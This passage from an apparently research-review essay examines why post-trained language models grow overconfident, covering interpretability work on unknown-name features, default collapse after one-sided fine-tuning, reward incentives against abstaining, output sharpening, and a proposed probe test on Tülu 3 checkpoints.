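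Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, but the features also affected the chat version. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing the feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. As a control, they strengthened random features. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B, and the interventions were strong, at around twice the length of the hidden state.

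Even after post-training, a model may fail to use internal information about whether its answers are right. Ferrando and colleagues looked at questions that an instruction-tuned Gemma model answered rather than declined. A feature at layer 13 of 18, near the start of the late layers, separated the right answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 73%.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model continues plain text about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it guesses that he plays pickleball. When it responds as an assistant, it replies that it can't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for familiar names and topics suppress them. For Michael Jordan, the suppression is strong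 and the model answers "basketball". Artificially activating the familiar-name features for Batkin made the model hallucinate an answer about his sport.

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the answer is not. Asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he did not write. The familiar-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. The mechanism could fail in a similar way on an unprecedented request in routine words, if the familiar words suppress the doubt that the rest of the request should cause. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment tested only names and facts.

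A simplified version of the mechanism shows how a model can become overconfident without losing its internal signal of familiarity. Suppose the model declines to answer whenever $b-f$ is above zero, where $b$ is its default level of doubt and $f$ is the familiarity of the name. Let $f$ be 0 for Batkin and 3 for Jordan. With $b=2$, the model declines the question about Batkin and answers the one about Jordan. If further training lowers $b$ to $-1$, it answers both questions, even though the values of $f$ haven't changed.

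These experiments are evidence against the strong claim that post-training destroys signals of unfamiliarity. Haiku responded differently to Batkin and Jordan, so the distinction must have reached its last layer. But neither study separates preference tuning from SFT or measures effective rank, so some weakening of the signal is still possible. The account of Haiku is also incomplete, because activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

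### Default collapse and lost steerability

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer reported a different kind of loss. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas, always favouring one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. They used SFT on all three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama.

The models came to favour the trained side even on new topics, which the researchers call default collapse. They also became harder to steer, following instructions to take the other side less often. For SFT, the researchers checked whether the models were refusing to take the other side or could no longer tell which response matched it. Most failures to follow an instruction came with a failure to recognise the matching response. Further training on recognition questions alone made the models much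 easier to steer again but left most of the default preference in place.

The models in the study were supposed to follow a stated perspective on ordinary topics, not recognize unfamiliar inputs. The evidence also concerns their responses, not the geometry of their late layers. It is relevant because one-sided training can weaken a model's ability to make a distinction, as well as its willingness to act on it. But the training was deliberately narrow, and Dierking and colleagues caution that it does not represent how developers train released models.

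### Other causes of overconfidence

Rewards for confident answers can make a model overconfident without changing what it can distinguish. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right gains from answering if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always gives a better expected score than abstaining. With a penalty of $c=1$, the model should answer only when its chance of being right, $p$, is above 50%, and with $c=3$, only above 75%. A verifiable reward that gives nothing for "I don't know" has the same effect as $c=0$, and raters who prefer assertive answers create a similar incentive in preference data. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such rewards explain why reasoning models abstain less, though they did not test this by changing the reward.

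Another possible cause is the sharpening of output distributions under RLHF and DPO. If sharpening multiplies all token scores by the same factor, dividing them by that factor restores the original confidence. Slocum and colleagues say that such temperature scaling works well for single-token choices in multiple-choice questions but quickly degrades longer text. Sharpening also depends on the choice of preference pairs. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept the DPO loss but chose unusual good responses as winners and common poor ones as losers. When asked to invent characters, the resulting model gave details that were up to 46% more varied than those from a model trained with standard DPO pairs, but the paper did not study calibration.

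Uniform sharpening probably isn't the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues measured how well the variation among sampled answers separates right answers from wrong ones. They report an AUROC of 78% for base models and 51%, close to guessing, for instruction-tuned models. In a simple choice between two answers, rescaling the scores would not change how the answers rank by variation, so it would not lower the AUROC. However, Huang and colleagues describe drawing repeated samples only for confident errors, so it is unclear which answers these AUROCs cover. If they cover only confident answers, a low figure would be less surprising, because those samples vary little to begin with.

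Fine-tuning a model on facts it hasn't already learned could also train it to guess confidently. Suppose an SFT example gives the birth year of an obscure footballer. If the model's earlier training data didn't mention him, it can reduce its loss by memorising the year, but it may also learn to respond to unfamiliar names with a specific date. Huang and colleagues make a related argument about DPO. They infer that if the reference model gives very low probability to both answers in a pair about an unknown fact, the ever-growing margin between them makes the trained model's top token almost certain. That doesn't follow from the loss alone, because likelihood displacement can move the probability to a third answer.

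The causes make different predictions, which a researcher could test on the Tülu 3 checkpoints:

| Cause | Confidence in right answers compared with wrong ones | Signal of unfamiliarity in the final hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly sharper outputs | Order mostly unchanged | Remains |
| Rewards for confident answers | Order can change | Can remain |
| Training on unknown facts | Order gets worse for unfamiliar questions | Can remain |
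| Feature collapse | Order gets worse for unfamiliar questions | Disappears |

Only the last column separates feature collapse from the other causes. To test for collapse, a researcher could train a new probe on each checkpoint's final hidden states to distinguish known names from unknown ones, and record how often the model expresses doubt about the same names. If the probe's accuracy stayed level through DPO while the model expressed less doubt, the cause would be how the model uses that information.
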